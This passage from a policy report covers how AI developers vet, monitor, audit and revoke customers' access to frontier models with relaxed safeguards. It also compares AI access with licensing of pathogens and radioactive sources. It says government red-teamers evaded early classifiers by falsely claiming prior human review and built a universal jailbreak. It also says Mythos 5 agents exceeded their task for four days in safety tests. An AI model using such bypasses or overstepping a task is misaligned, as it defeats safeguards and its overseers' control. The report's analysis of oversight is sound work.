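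On 1 September, Anthropic partly relented by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers store the data themselves, and by letting eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this temporary arrangement to customers' own internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse, but is less likely to discover misuse without stored data.

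An exemption also carries over to internal work in the Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic's guidance does not exclude the higher tiers. This is a weakness in Red Team Access, where the real-time safeguards blocked nothing in Anthropic's own benchmark. If Anthropic also keeps no record, it has little chance of noticing when an approved team attacks the wrong target.

Anthropic could have reduced this risk by exempting Fable users but not teams with permission to write exploits. The argument for exempting both is that a bank's security team may handle the company's most confidential information. But confidentiality is a weak reason to have no record at all, because the bank could hold the record itself.

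### The limits on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. For earlier Claude models, AWS had kept customers' data inside its own systems. In June, customers who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

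According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company no longer passes Fable traffic to Anthropic, but keeps it for up to 30 days and may review it. Customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero data retention until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

These changes have had the odd effect that the only Bedrock customers who can get looser cybersecurity safeguards are those whose requests nobody stores. The Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated flags by default, which Bedrock does not yet support, according to Anthropic's guidance. For now, Anthropic therefore accepts Bedrock customers only if they are exempt from data retention.

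The two companies' accounts are hard to reconcile, because AWS says its own staff can review flagged Fable traffic. Anthropic may mean a review whose results it receives, but its guidance doesn't explain this. Bedrock customers in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will be able to apply for the programme once that system is available to them.

Before that happens, the main arrangements compare as follows:

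| Arrangement | What is stored | Who holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Mythos-class models | All traffic, for 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers, if flagged |
| Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS reviewers, if flagged |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS describes automated checks only |
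| Temporary zero data retention | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | All traffic, for 30 days | The customer | The customer's staff |

Storing only flagged traffic, as AWS does for most OpenAI models, protects more of a customer's privacy. But if every step of an attack looks harmless, the classifier flags nothing and there is no record to examine later.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

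Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November, and eligible customers can now use the system through Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service is still to come. The process has five steps:

1. The customer sets up cloud storage under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Prompts and answers move into that storage, and Anthropic and the cloud company delete their temporary copies.
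3. Monitoring software scans the stored data from time to time. Metz reports that each scan takes 15 minutes.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm and the flagged conversations but leaves out their text.
5. The customer's security team reads the conversations and decides what to do.

Anthropic gets an alert but can't open the conversations. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reports its findings to Anthropic. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring software, and the data never leaves that company's environment.

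Under this "zero data retention" arrangement, Anthropic keeps no conversations, but the customer has to keep them for 30 days, so an investigator could still examine them with the customer's cooperation.

More than 100 businesses helped Anthropic design the system, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Their published endorsements are about who controls the data. The endorsements show that large companies find the arrangement acceptable, but they don't measure how much misuse it detects.

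The system works much better for some of the five failures than for others. A bank has good reason to act on an alert if an intruder steals its credentials or an agent breaks into its database. But if the bank's managers have approved an attack on a competitor, they will be reviewing the evidence against themselves. Anthropic would see that an alert exists and what kind of harm it concerns, but would have to trust the customer's explanation.

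A customer could also fail to read its alerts. Large banks have staff on duty at all hours, but a ten-person testing firm may not see a weekend alert until Monday. For the higher security tiers, Anthropic could require customers to respond within a fixed time and suspend their access if they don't. It could also ask an independent reviewer, cleared to see the customer's data, to check serious cases.

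OpenAI is working on the same problem. In August it announced Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide customers' prompts from OpenAI even while the model processes them. Nobody at OpenAI could then read a suspicious conversation, so automated checks inside the sealed system or the customer would have to detect misuse.

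### What monitoring costs in confidentiality

Clients trust lawyers, hospitals and banks with information that the law often protects, and many of these organisations have strict rules on who may see it. If an AI developer keeps that information for 30 days, they have to notify customers and change contracts, even if nobody at the developer reads it.

Monitoring security work can also make attacks easier. A testing firm's prompts may describe flaws that its clients have not repaired, and the model's answers may contain working attacks. If one developer stores this material for hundreds of approved firms, a thief who breaks in gets a list of targets.

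Customer-held storage reduces this danger because a thief would have to break into each customer separately. But it also makes the records easier to tamper with, since an administrator who is misusing the model may control the storage and its keys. Customers could prevent this by using storage in which nobody can alter or delete records for 30 days, and by giving the keys to someone outside the team that uses the model.

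Forrester is also concerned that the government might gain access to stored data, and notes that the 30-day period matches the one in Trump's June order. The match is probably a coincidence, because that order was about testing new models, not storing customers' conversations. But the general concern is reasonable, because a court or agency with the legal power to demand data can obtain only what somebody has kept.

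On balance, there is a strong case for keeping a record of use by anyone permitted to write exploits or test critical systems. The possible harm is large, there are few real-time blocks, and these customers chose to apply for special access. The case is weaker for a law firm that uses Fable to summarise documents with all the safeguards on, but Anthropic's June rule treated both kinds of customer alike.

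### What prompts reveal about authorisation

Neither a single request nor a complete record of the customer's prompts can establish whether the system's owner has hired the tester. The tester could paste in a signed contract, but the model can't distinguish a real signature from a forged one.

Prompts can reveal activity that contradicts a user's stated purpose. If a penetration tester's contract covers one server and the prompts show work on another, the developer has reason to ask questions. A request for a ransom note would be stronger evidence of misuse. Asking how to avoid detection by the target's security staff is ambiguous, because companies often hire testers to find out whether their staff will notice an intruder.

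A developer could check authorisation outside the conversation. Anthropic already does something similar when customers link a cloud account to the programme, by having them run a command that proves they administer the account. For a security test, the developer could give the tester a random code and ask the target's owner to publish it on the system. If the code appeared there, it would show that someone who controls the system had agreed to the test.

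This check would not work for every job. An intruder who already controlled the system could also publish the code, and a bug bounty hunter usually deals with a company's public rules instead of its staff. In a real emergency, the delay might do more harm than the check prevents. The check would be most useful for planned tests of critical systems, where the owner has to be involved anyway.

### Suspension and revocation

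Several parties can end a customer's access:

- **The customer's administrator** can remove a user or switch off relaxed access for a workspace. This is the quickest response to a stolen password, because the administrator doesn't need to convince anyone else.
- **The developer** can narrow or withdraw access for the whole organisation. OpenAI can also leave an account open but make the model refuse more, as Astra does for accounts flagged as high-risk.
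- **The cloud company** can cut off a customer independently. AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if a customer breaks the rules or fails to answer questions about its use.
- **The government** can restrict a model for many customers at once, as the Commerce Department did in June.

How quickly an organisation responds depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the problem. In the July tests, the AI Security Institute contained the agents within about an hour of discovering what they were doing, but the agents had been active over four days, from 25 to 28 July. The institute had set up the tests itself and could stop them without consulting anyone.

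With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the delay lasts until the software runs its next scan and someone at the customer reads the alert and decides whether it is serious. Anthropic can't read the conversations to speed this up. It could suspend an account based on the alert alone, but it would risk cutting off an honest customer while it is under attack.

Customers learn different things depending on who acts. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account, so a customer that doesn't check that inbox could lose access without knowing AWS had a concern. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it put a notice on its website and published a statement about the government's letter. In its guidance for the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic doesn't promise such an explanation to an individual customer that loses access, and it gives no deadline for a review.

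An honest customer can't correct a mistake without knowing what it is suspected of doing. The developer could tell a named contact at the organisation which rule may have been broken and when, without describing the detection method. If the contact is also under suspicion, the developer could tell a company officer instead.

Anthropic already has a security contact and a named officer to call at firms that use Claude to serve clients. Those firms' clients also need to know when access is suspended. A hospital whose security firm loses access during an attack will have to find other help quickly, and at present it depends on the firm to tell it about the suspension.

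## Independent audits of unlock decisions

A developer that monitors its customers can discover that one has misused its access. People outside the company still can't tell whether the developer should have approved that customer. An independent auditor could find out, but auditing a trusted-access programme can mean four different examinations, and existing outside checks mostly cover one.

### Four objects of audit

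| Object | Question | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Did the developer follow its rules? | Application files, including rejected ones, the rules in force that day, the reviewer's name and reasons |
| The variant | Does it unlock only what the developer approved? | The variant itself, a written list of what it should and should not answer, the settings on customers' accounts |
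| Its use | Did approved users keep to the terms? | Records of requests, system owners' permission for tests, alerts and the response to each |
| The programme | Did the benefits exceed the harms? | Flaws repaired, research completed, confirmed misuse, honest applicants turned away |

An audit of unlock decisions can find no problems even when another part of the system has failed badly. The private group that used Claude Mythos Preview did so without applying for access, so an auditor could have read every Glasswing partner's file and found nothing wrong. An audit of use would have been more likely to detect the group, because it would cover sign-in records.

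An audit of unlock decisions checks them against the existing rules. Anthropic accepts one recent CVE credit as a testing firm's credential for Red Team Access, so approving a dishonest firm that has one may comply fully with the rules. Whether one credit should be enough is a matter for a review of the programme, rather than an audit of its decisions.

An auditor has to test a variant with both requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. On a verified scientist's account, for example, the model should answer BioTIER's middle set of prompts and refuse the most dangerous set. When safeguards are relaxed through account exemptions, the auditor also has to compare the settings on real accounts with what the developer approved.

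The programme is the hardest to audit because the auditor has to estimate what would have happened without it. If two similar firms apply in the same week and a backlog makes one wait two months longer, the auditor could compare how many flaws each repaired in the meantime. Comparing approved firms with rejected ones would be misleading because the developer chose the approved firms partly for their skill. Misuse is harder to compare this way because it is rare and often goes unnoticed.

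### How many files to read

Suppose that 2% of a developer's approvals break its rules and the auditor picks files at random. The chance that a sample of 50 contains no bad approval is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The auditor therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one. With a sample of 150, the chance rises to 95%. In general:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

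Here v is the share of approvals that break the rules and n is the number of files in the sample.

If none of the 150 files contains a violation, the auditor can be fairly confident that the true violation rate is below about 2%, but not that it is zero. If 3 of the 150 contain violations, the best estimate is 2%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5.7%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every violation. If the true rate is 2% and the auditor recognises only 70% of violations, the chance of finding at least one in 150 files is 88%.

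Random sampling is a poor way to find rare and serious mistakes. If one approval in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 150 has only a 14% chance of including a dangerous one. An auditor should therefore read every file in the most dangerous access tier and sample the others.

An auditor can't detect wrongful refusals from a sample of approvals, however large, because it contains no rejected applications. In the earlier screening example, the developer approved 9,483 people and rejected 517, of whom 499 were honest. An auditor who read all 9,483 approvals would find none of those 499. The developer could even improve its audit result by rejecting anyone it had the slightest doubt about.

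The auditor needs a second sample, drawn from rejected applications, and has to sort the rejections by cause. If a reviewer overlooked a valid certificate, the decision broke the rules. If a skilled one-person consultancy was rejected because the rules require two certified testers, the decision followed the rules, and the fault may lie in the programme. Neither sample includes people who read the requirements and never applied.

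### What existing checks examine

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It can contain good evidence about a variant, but it isn't an independent audit, because the developer is reporting on its own decisions.

Government testing comes closer to an independent audit. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested Anthropic's classifiers under voluntary agreements. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them safeguard prototypes before release, internal documentation and the classifiers' scores. It also gave them versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and refine it against harder ones.

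The testers found they could bypass the early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. This account comes from Anthropic, but a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product, so the account is good evidence that the testing was serious.

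Those tests mostly checked whether someone without permission could defeat the safeguards. For a relaxed variant, an auditor also needs to know whether the remaining blocks hold against a user who has permission for everything else. Testers who already receive models at several levels of protection could test this on the tiers customers actually get.

In June 2026, Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the partners could test both before "broad release". A variant that goes to a few dozen organisations may never have a broad release, so the promise would be more useful for auditing unlocks if it named relaxed variants.

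In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could in principle read application files and follow a case from approval to revocation, which is difficult for a tester who receives only a model. But Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, and they will examine customer approvals only if their terms give them the right to see the files.

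| Check | Decision | Variant | Use | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | No | Partly, by the developer | No | No |
| CAISI and AI Security Institute testing | No | Yes, mainly the general release's safeguards | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on their terms | Probably | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms |
| VulnCheck's count of repairs | No | No | No | Partly, benefits only |

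VulnCheck used Anthropic's public ledger, but nobody outside the companies has comparable data on approvals or on approved users' conduct. The US government sees the applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, but it helps decide them, so it can't audit those decisions independently.

### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own framework

Most new laws on advanced AI require developers to disclose information. Illinois SB 315, signed on 7 July 2026, adds independent verification to the self-reporting that California, New York and the European Union already require, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law has an equivalent audit requirement.

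The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets audit requirements for developers that train the largest models and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act leaves each developer to explain in its framework when a modification is substantial. A fine-tuned copy such as GPT-6 Cyber is plainly modified, and it would count as a frontier model if its parent did, because the act counts the computing power used to train the parent toward the threshold. An account exemption doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer could argue that it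 hasn't modified the model and doesn't have to publish a report, even if the exemption unlocks more than the copy does.

The act also doesn't count giving a model to a third party as deployment if the main purpose is to research, develop or evaluate the model. That exception shouldn't cover Project Glasswing, whose partners used Mythos 5 to examine their own software. It might cover the small group that tested GPT-6 Astra's security skills, depending on whether they were studying the model or using it for their work.

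The act doesn't mention decisions about individual customers, but the audit can still cover them. Each framework must describe how the developer reduces catastrophic risks. If the developer lists customer vetting as a safeguard, the auditor has to check whether the vetting took place. If the framework leaves vetting out, the auditor may have no reason to open an application file. The developer therefore has considerable influence over the scope of its own audit.

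The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the scope further. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the model must contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight.
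- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A penetration tester who personally directs a relaxed model in an attack on a hospital network probably meets none of these conditions, however much damage the attack does. A biologist who gets help from one with a weapon meets the first. The audit therefore suits Anthropic's programme for life scientists better than the security programmes, where developers have unlocked the most. It also covers agents that exceed their task, as Mythos 5 did in the AI Security Institute's July tests, if the possible harm is large enough.

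Illinois also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which leaves out much of what agencies do with relaxed models. A further exclusion covers information already public in a similar form, unless the source is another foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to justify an unlock because a rival's model would give the same answer.

### California and New York

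California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop its criteria. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

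SB 813 refers to assessing "an AI system or model in operation", and a relaxed variant with its vetting and monitoring could reasonably count as a system, whether or not the variant is a new model. A developer could therefore commission an audit of its access decisions, but it could also decline to, even if it had something to hide.

AB 1405, signed the same day, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The companion act defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, so customer vetting could be one of these controls, depending, as in Illinois, on whether the developer's own framework includes it.

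Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of New York's amended RAISE Act and California's earlier transparency law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A relaxed variant therefore probably raises the same difficulty about substantial modification in all three states, but the RAISE Act requires no independent audit, so no outside auditor would review the developer's answer in New York.

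### The EU and the White House Accord

The European Commission takes nearly the opposite approach to new versions. Its guidelines treat a general-purpose model as the same model throughout its life unless another company significantly modifies it, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that fine-tuning by the original provider is part of the same lifecycle. GPT-6 Cyber would therefore be a later stage of GPT-6 Astra, not a new model.

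artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a provider's obligations under the EU AI Act continue through changes made after release. This is an advantage over the Illinois rule, because a developer can't escape the obligations by describing an unlock as a minor adjustment. The disadvantage is that an unlock doesn't create a new model with its own starting point for review. Unless the provider's risk assessment covers the relaxed tiers separately, an evaluation of the general release could hide how they differ from it.

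The EU's code of practice gives developers a detailed way to meet these obligations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. If a company counts vetting as risk management, an auditor could use those records to reconstruct an old approval. Signatories must also report, within two days, incidents that affect critical infrastructure. A misuse that shut down a power station without killing anyone might have to be reported under the code but might not meet the Illinois definition of a critical incident.

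The code also calls for independent external evaluation of models. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can skip this evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator or shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity is judged partly by benchmark results, which would be a bad basis for exempting a relaxed variant because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 score almost the same on scientific tasks but differ greatly in what they refuse. Even a full evaluation of the model wouldn't assess the customers who receive it.

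Under the White House Accord, a company could include its access decisions among the internal controls that its external auditor examines, or leave them out.

| Rule | Is a relaxed variant a new model or substantial change? | Are access decisions within the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's framework determines this | Only if the framework relies on them |
| California SB 813 | Not addressed | Possibly, in a voluntary audit |
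| California AB 1405 | Not addressed | It regulates auditors and doesn't require an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably the same difficulty as in Illinois | No independent audit required |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The same model, if the original developer changes it | External evaluation covers models, not approvals |
| White House Accord | Not addressed | Depends on the controls each company includes |

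Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Illinois already partly does this by requiring developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Lawmakers could require a similar summary for each relaxed tier. They could also define a substantial modification by its effect, so that loosening a safeguard against a catastrophic risk counts even if no one has retrained the model.

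### What a public report should contain

Most people will never see an audit file, but a developer could publish enough for outsiders to notice when something has changed. The report should cover a fixed period, such as three months, and use the same definitions each time. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to publish only a few of the necessary figures:

| Figure | Detail needed | What the developers publish |
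|---|---|---|
| Applications | Tier and type of applicant | No totals |
| Approvals | The same, with actual waiting times | Anthropic gives the approximate size of Glasswing and its target review times |
| Refusals | The same, with the main reason | No totals |
| Appeals | Number received and number successful | No totals |
| Revocations | Who acted, the reason and any reinstatement | No totals |
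| Confirmed misuse | Severity and who discovered it | Anthropic describes some cases but gives no total for approved users |
| Safeguard changes | Date, field and users affected | Both announce major changes, without a regular record |

An increase in confirmed misuse could mean that customers are behaving worse or that the developer has become better at catching them, so the report should separate cases by who found them. If victims discover most of the misuse, the monitoring is failing. The developer should also give the share of accounts with no stored records, because finding no misuse in those accounts is very weak evidence that none occurred.

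The success rate of appeals can overstate how many rejections were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If 100 of 517 rejected applicants appeal and 60 succeed, the developer has corrected 60 mistakes, but the error rate across all 517 rejections may be lower than 60%. An audit of randomly chosen rejections would give a better estimate.

Publishing totals would reveal little to an attacker, but small numbers can identify a customer. If only one power company applied in a quarter and the report lists one refusal in that category, competitors may guess which company was refused. The developer could combine small categories or delay publishing them for a year. It could also say which field a safeguard change affects and what the change does, without explaining how the classifier works.

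### Who pays the auditor

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. California's SB 813 has a similar rule on fees and requires the agency to consider whether an auditor is free of the developer's control. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

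California also weakened one protection while debating AB 1405. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final act bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterwards therefore has a reason to be lenient.

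Commercial partnerships create another conflict of interest. KPMG and PwC, accounting firms of the kind companies often hire as auditors, are partners in OpenAI's programme to bring its cyber models to clients. If either firm audited that programme, it would have a business interest in a favourable report. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its independence rules if they meet certain conditions. This may sensibly avoid duplicate regulation, but it makes it important that the accountants' own rules cover this case.

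Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but they have other conflicts of interest. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls, and other agencies are developers' customers. Anthropic has also promised the government computing power and staff to support testing. This support makes the tests better, but testers who rely on a company's voluntary cooperation may hesitate to offend it. One remedy would be for a public body to choose the auditor from a register and charge the developer.

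### Access to confidential files

An auditor of access decisions would see passports, clients' names and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Illinois gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and can forbid copying or even note-taking.

Those restrictions reduce the risk of a leak but make the auditor's work harder to check. To partly offset this, the act requires the audit report to explain the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, describe and justify the redactions, and keep the full report until five years after the model's deployment ends.

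The larger problem is that the developer may not have the evidence. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers hold their own records of use and Anthropic can't open them. The Illinois act gives the auditor no clear right to demand files from customers such as a bank or testing firm. The developer could solve this in advance by approving only customers that agree to show their records to an auditor. For classified work, the auditor would need a security clearance.

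### Who is liable when an approved user causes harm

Suppose an employee of an approved testing firm uses a relaxed model to break into a hospital's computer systems and demand a ransom. The employee is responsible but may have no money or be beyond the reach of the courts. The hospital will consider suing the testing firm, which chose its users and vouched for their background checks, and then the developer.

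To win an ordinary negligence case against the developer, the hospital would generally have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the harm. The developer could reply that the employee's crime was the real cause, and the hospital could answer that the developer vets applicants precisely to prevent such crimes. The outcome would be uncertain, but the application file would matter a great deal. A developer that followed a sensible published rule is in a much better position than one whose reviewer skipped a check for a valuable customer.

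Victims can't sue under the Illinois act. Only the attorney general can, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit requirement covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the penalty alone is a weak deterrent. But the act preserves rights under other laws, so the hospital could still sue for negligence.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have given developers more protection by presuming that they took reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified their model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The hospital would have had to prove that the developer had not taken reasonable care, probably without having seen the developer's files before the lawsuit. The final act makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. This is fairer to victims, although it gives developers less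 reason to volunteer for an audit.

The final wording mentions that an audit took place but not what the auditor found. A court should also ask whether the auditor examined the model variant or the developer's approval decisions. Evidence that the variant's remaining blocks worked as intended doesn't show that the developer was careful in approving the testing firm. A developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to commission an audit of the variant but not of its own approval decisions, because a written finding that it had ignored its own rules would be valuable evidence for the hospital.

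## How licences control other dual-use goods

Public authorities already decide who can handle several other dual-use goods. Vaccine researchers need anthrax bacteria, hospitals treat cancer with radioactive sources, pharmacologists study banned drugs, and security testers send attack tools abroad. The United States has a separate licensing regime for each:

| | Dangerous pathogens | Radioactive sources | Schedule I drugs | Intrusion software |
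|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues permission | Health or agriculture department | Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state | Drug Enforcement Administration | Commerce Department, though many exports need no application |
| What the applicant must prove | Secure premises, described work, staff who pass an FBI check | Legitimate use, trained staff, suitable premises | Qualifications, a research plan, secure storage | Under the main exception, nothing in advance |
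| What is recorded | Stocks, access, every transfer | Stocks, and national tracking of the largest sources | Stocks, receipts and use | The exporter's own records, for five years |
| Who inspects | The issuing departments | The commission or the state | The Drug Enforcement Administration | The Commerce Department can demand records |
| How permission ends | After three years at most, or by suspension or revocation | On the licence's expiry date, or by order | After a year unless renewed, or by suspension or revocation | Expiry or revocation of the licence, or withdrawal of the exception |

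### Dangerous pathogens

A 1996 US law mainly covered transfers of dangerous pathogens. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, Congress extended control to the people who handle such pathogens, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture now jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. "Select agents" are the listed pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and ricin.

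A laboratory's application lists its premises, the agents it wants, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which permits only the work it describes. The laboratory appoints a responsible official, who has the authority to act for the organisation and must ensure it follows the rules. This official and everyone with access must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction.

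Laboratories need approval before each transfer and must immediately report any theft, loss or release. In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered organisations, 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Releases include workers' exposures inside the laboratory, and the programme says that none of the releases caused illness. The number of release reports may be high partly because laboratories report accidents honestly. The absence of reported thefts is weaker evidence that none occurred, because a thief can grow a new culture from a trace too small to show up in an inventory.

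Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and did not suspend or revoke any registration. They referred one organisation to the Department of Agriculture's investigators and told the FBI about 14 matters that might involve crimes. A suspended laboratory must stop work but can keep its agents in secure storage, according to the official guide *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*.

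The list also limits what the programme can control. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the programme's rules on synthetic genetic material cover only whole genomes, so someone can hold shorter dangerous sequences without registering.

### Radioactive sources

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses radioactive materials in 11 states. The other 39, known as agreement states, issue their own licences under compatible rules. Regulators sort sources into five categories by the harm they could do to someone nearby. A category 3 source contains 1 to 10 times the amount that could cause permanent injury. Category 2 starts at 10 times that amount, and category 1 starts at 1,000 times.

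The controls are much stricter for categories 1 and 2 than for category 3. Staff who can reach category 1 and 2 materials unescorted need a background investigation, and licensees report each sale or transfer to a national tracking system by the end of the next business day. Sellers must check the buyer's licence with the regulator or in an official database, whereas for category 3 they can accept a copy of the licence. A buyer can therefore accumulate a category 2 amount by buying several category 3 sources, without facing the stricter checks.

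### Forged credentials

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested this system using fictitious companies. It is concerned about dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

| Report | Design | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two companies that existed only on paper | Two licence applications | One licence granted, one application withdrawn. Two suppliers then offered a category 3 amount in total |
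| 2016 | Three companies with empty rented premises | Three licence applications | One licence granted, two refused. Two suppliers then agreed to sell a category 2 amount in total |
| 2022 | Shell companies with forged licences | Orders from two American suppliers and at least one foreign supplier | Both American suppliers shipped category 3 sources. The foreign supplier exposed the forgery |

In 2006 GAO had also shown that investigators could bring radioactive material into the country with a fraudulent licence.

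Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) report in *Nuclear Security* that the NRC licensed the investigators' first company in about four weeks without visiting it. An NRC examiner asked the investigators to promise that their machines would return to the company's office between jobs. They faxed the promise, although the company had no office. The licence came on ordinary paper, and they altered it to remove the limit on quantity. One supplier then offered them twice as many machines as they had asked for, with a volume discount. They withdrew their other application, to an agreement state, when an examiner there announced a visit.

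The NRC suspended its licensing programme while it looked for a remedy. In its July statement, the NRC (2007) promised to visit new applicants for these less dangerous materials or require them to attend a meeting. It also played down the danger, saying that a bomb made from the devices would give off as much radiation as a CAT scan. Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008) reports that an independent panel found the investigators had known every check in advance because the NRC published its guidance. The panel advised the NRC to review what it published and remove details that could help a malicious applicant.

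Investigators designed the second test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), to fail the new visits. They rented three empty spaces and left them unfurnished. One regulator refused a licence partly because it couldn't verify the safety officer's invented work history. Another wanted to see the equipment and safety measures in place before issuing one. The third accepted the company's promise to build its facilities and hire staff later, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

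The regulator that GAO fooled had the longest and most detailed application form of the three, and its latest performance review was satisfactory in every area. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. The outcome depended on whether the official at the site questioned the applicant's answers. The test involved only three regulators, but it suggests that the length of an application form is a poor measure of a vetting programme.

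The NRC's account is more favourable. White (2016), an NRC health physicist, stressed that GAO had succeeded in only one of three attempts. According to its answers to questions about the investigation, the NRC sent letters to the agreement states, improved its training and set up two working groups to look for weaknesses.

For the third test, investigators forged licences instead of applying for them. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, they set up five shell companies in four states and made the forgeries from images they had found online. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American suppliers accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped the sources. The investigators refused delivery, so the sources went back to the sellers. A foreign supplier called the state regulator to check the licence, although no US rule required this,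 and lost the sale as a result. The regulator recognised the forgery and contacted the FBI.

More careful site visits could not have stopped the third test, because no regulator met the applicants. Checking with the issuer did stop one purchase, and the American suppliers could also have checked. GAO's public reports don't give the number of other suppliers who refused to sell, so the tests' success rate can't be calculated. The tests do show that a genuine licence offers little protection if buyers can alter it and sellers don't have to check it.

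### Why the gap remained

After the 2016 test, GAO recommended that sellers verify licences for category 3 radioactive sources with the regulator, and that the national tracking system include those sources. In 2017 NRC staff concluded that the risk did not justify the cost of either change. But in 2021 the commissioners ordered work on a verification rule, and staff submitted a draft in December 2022.

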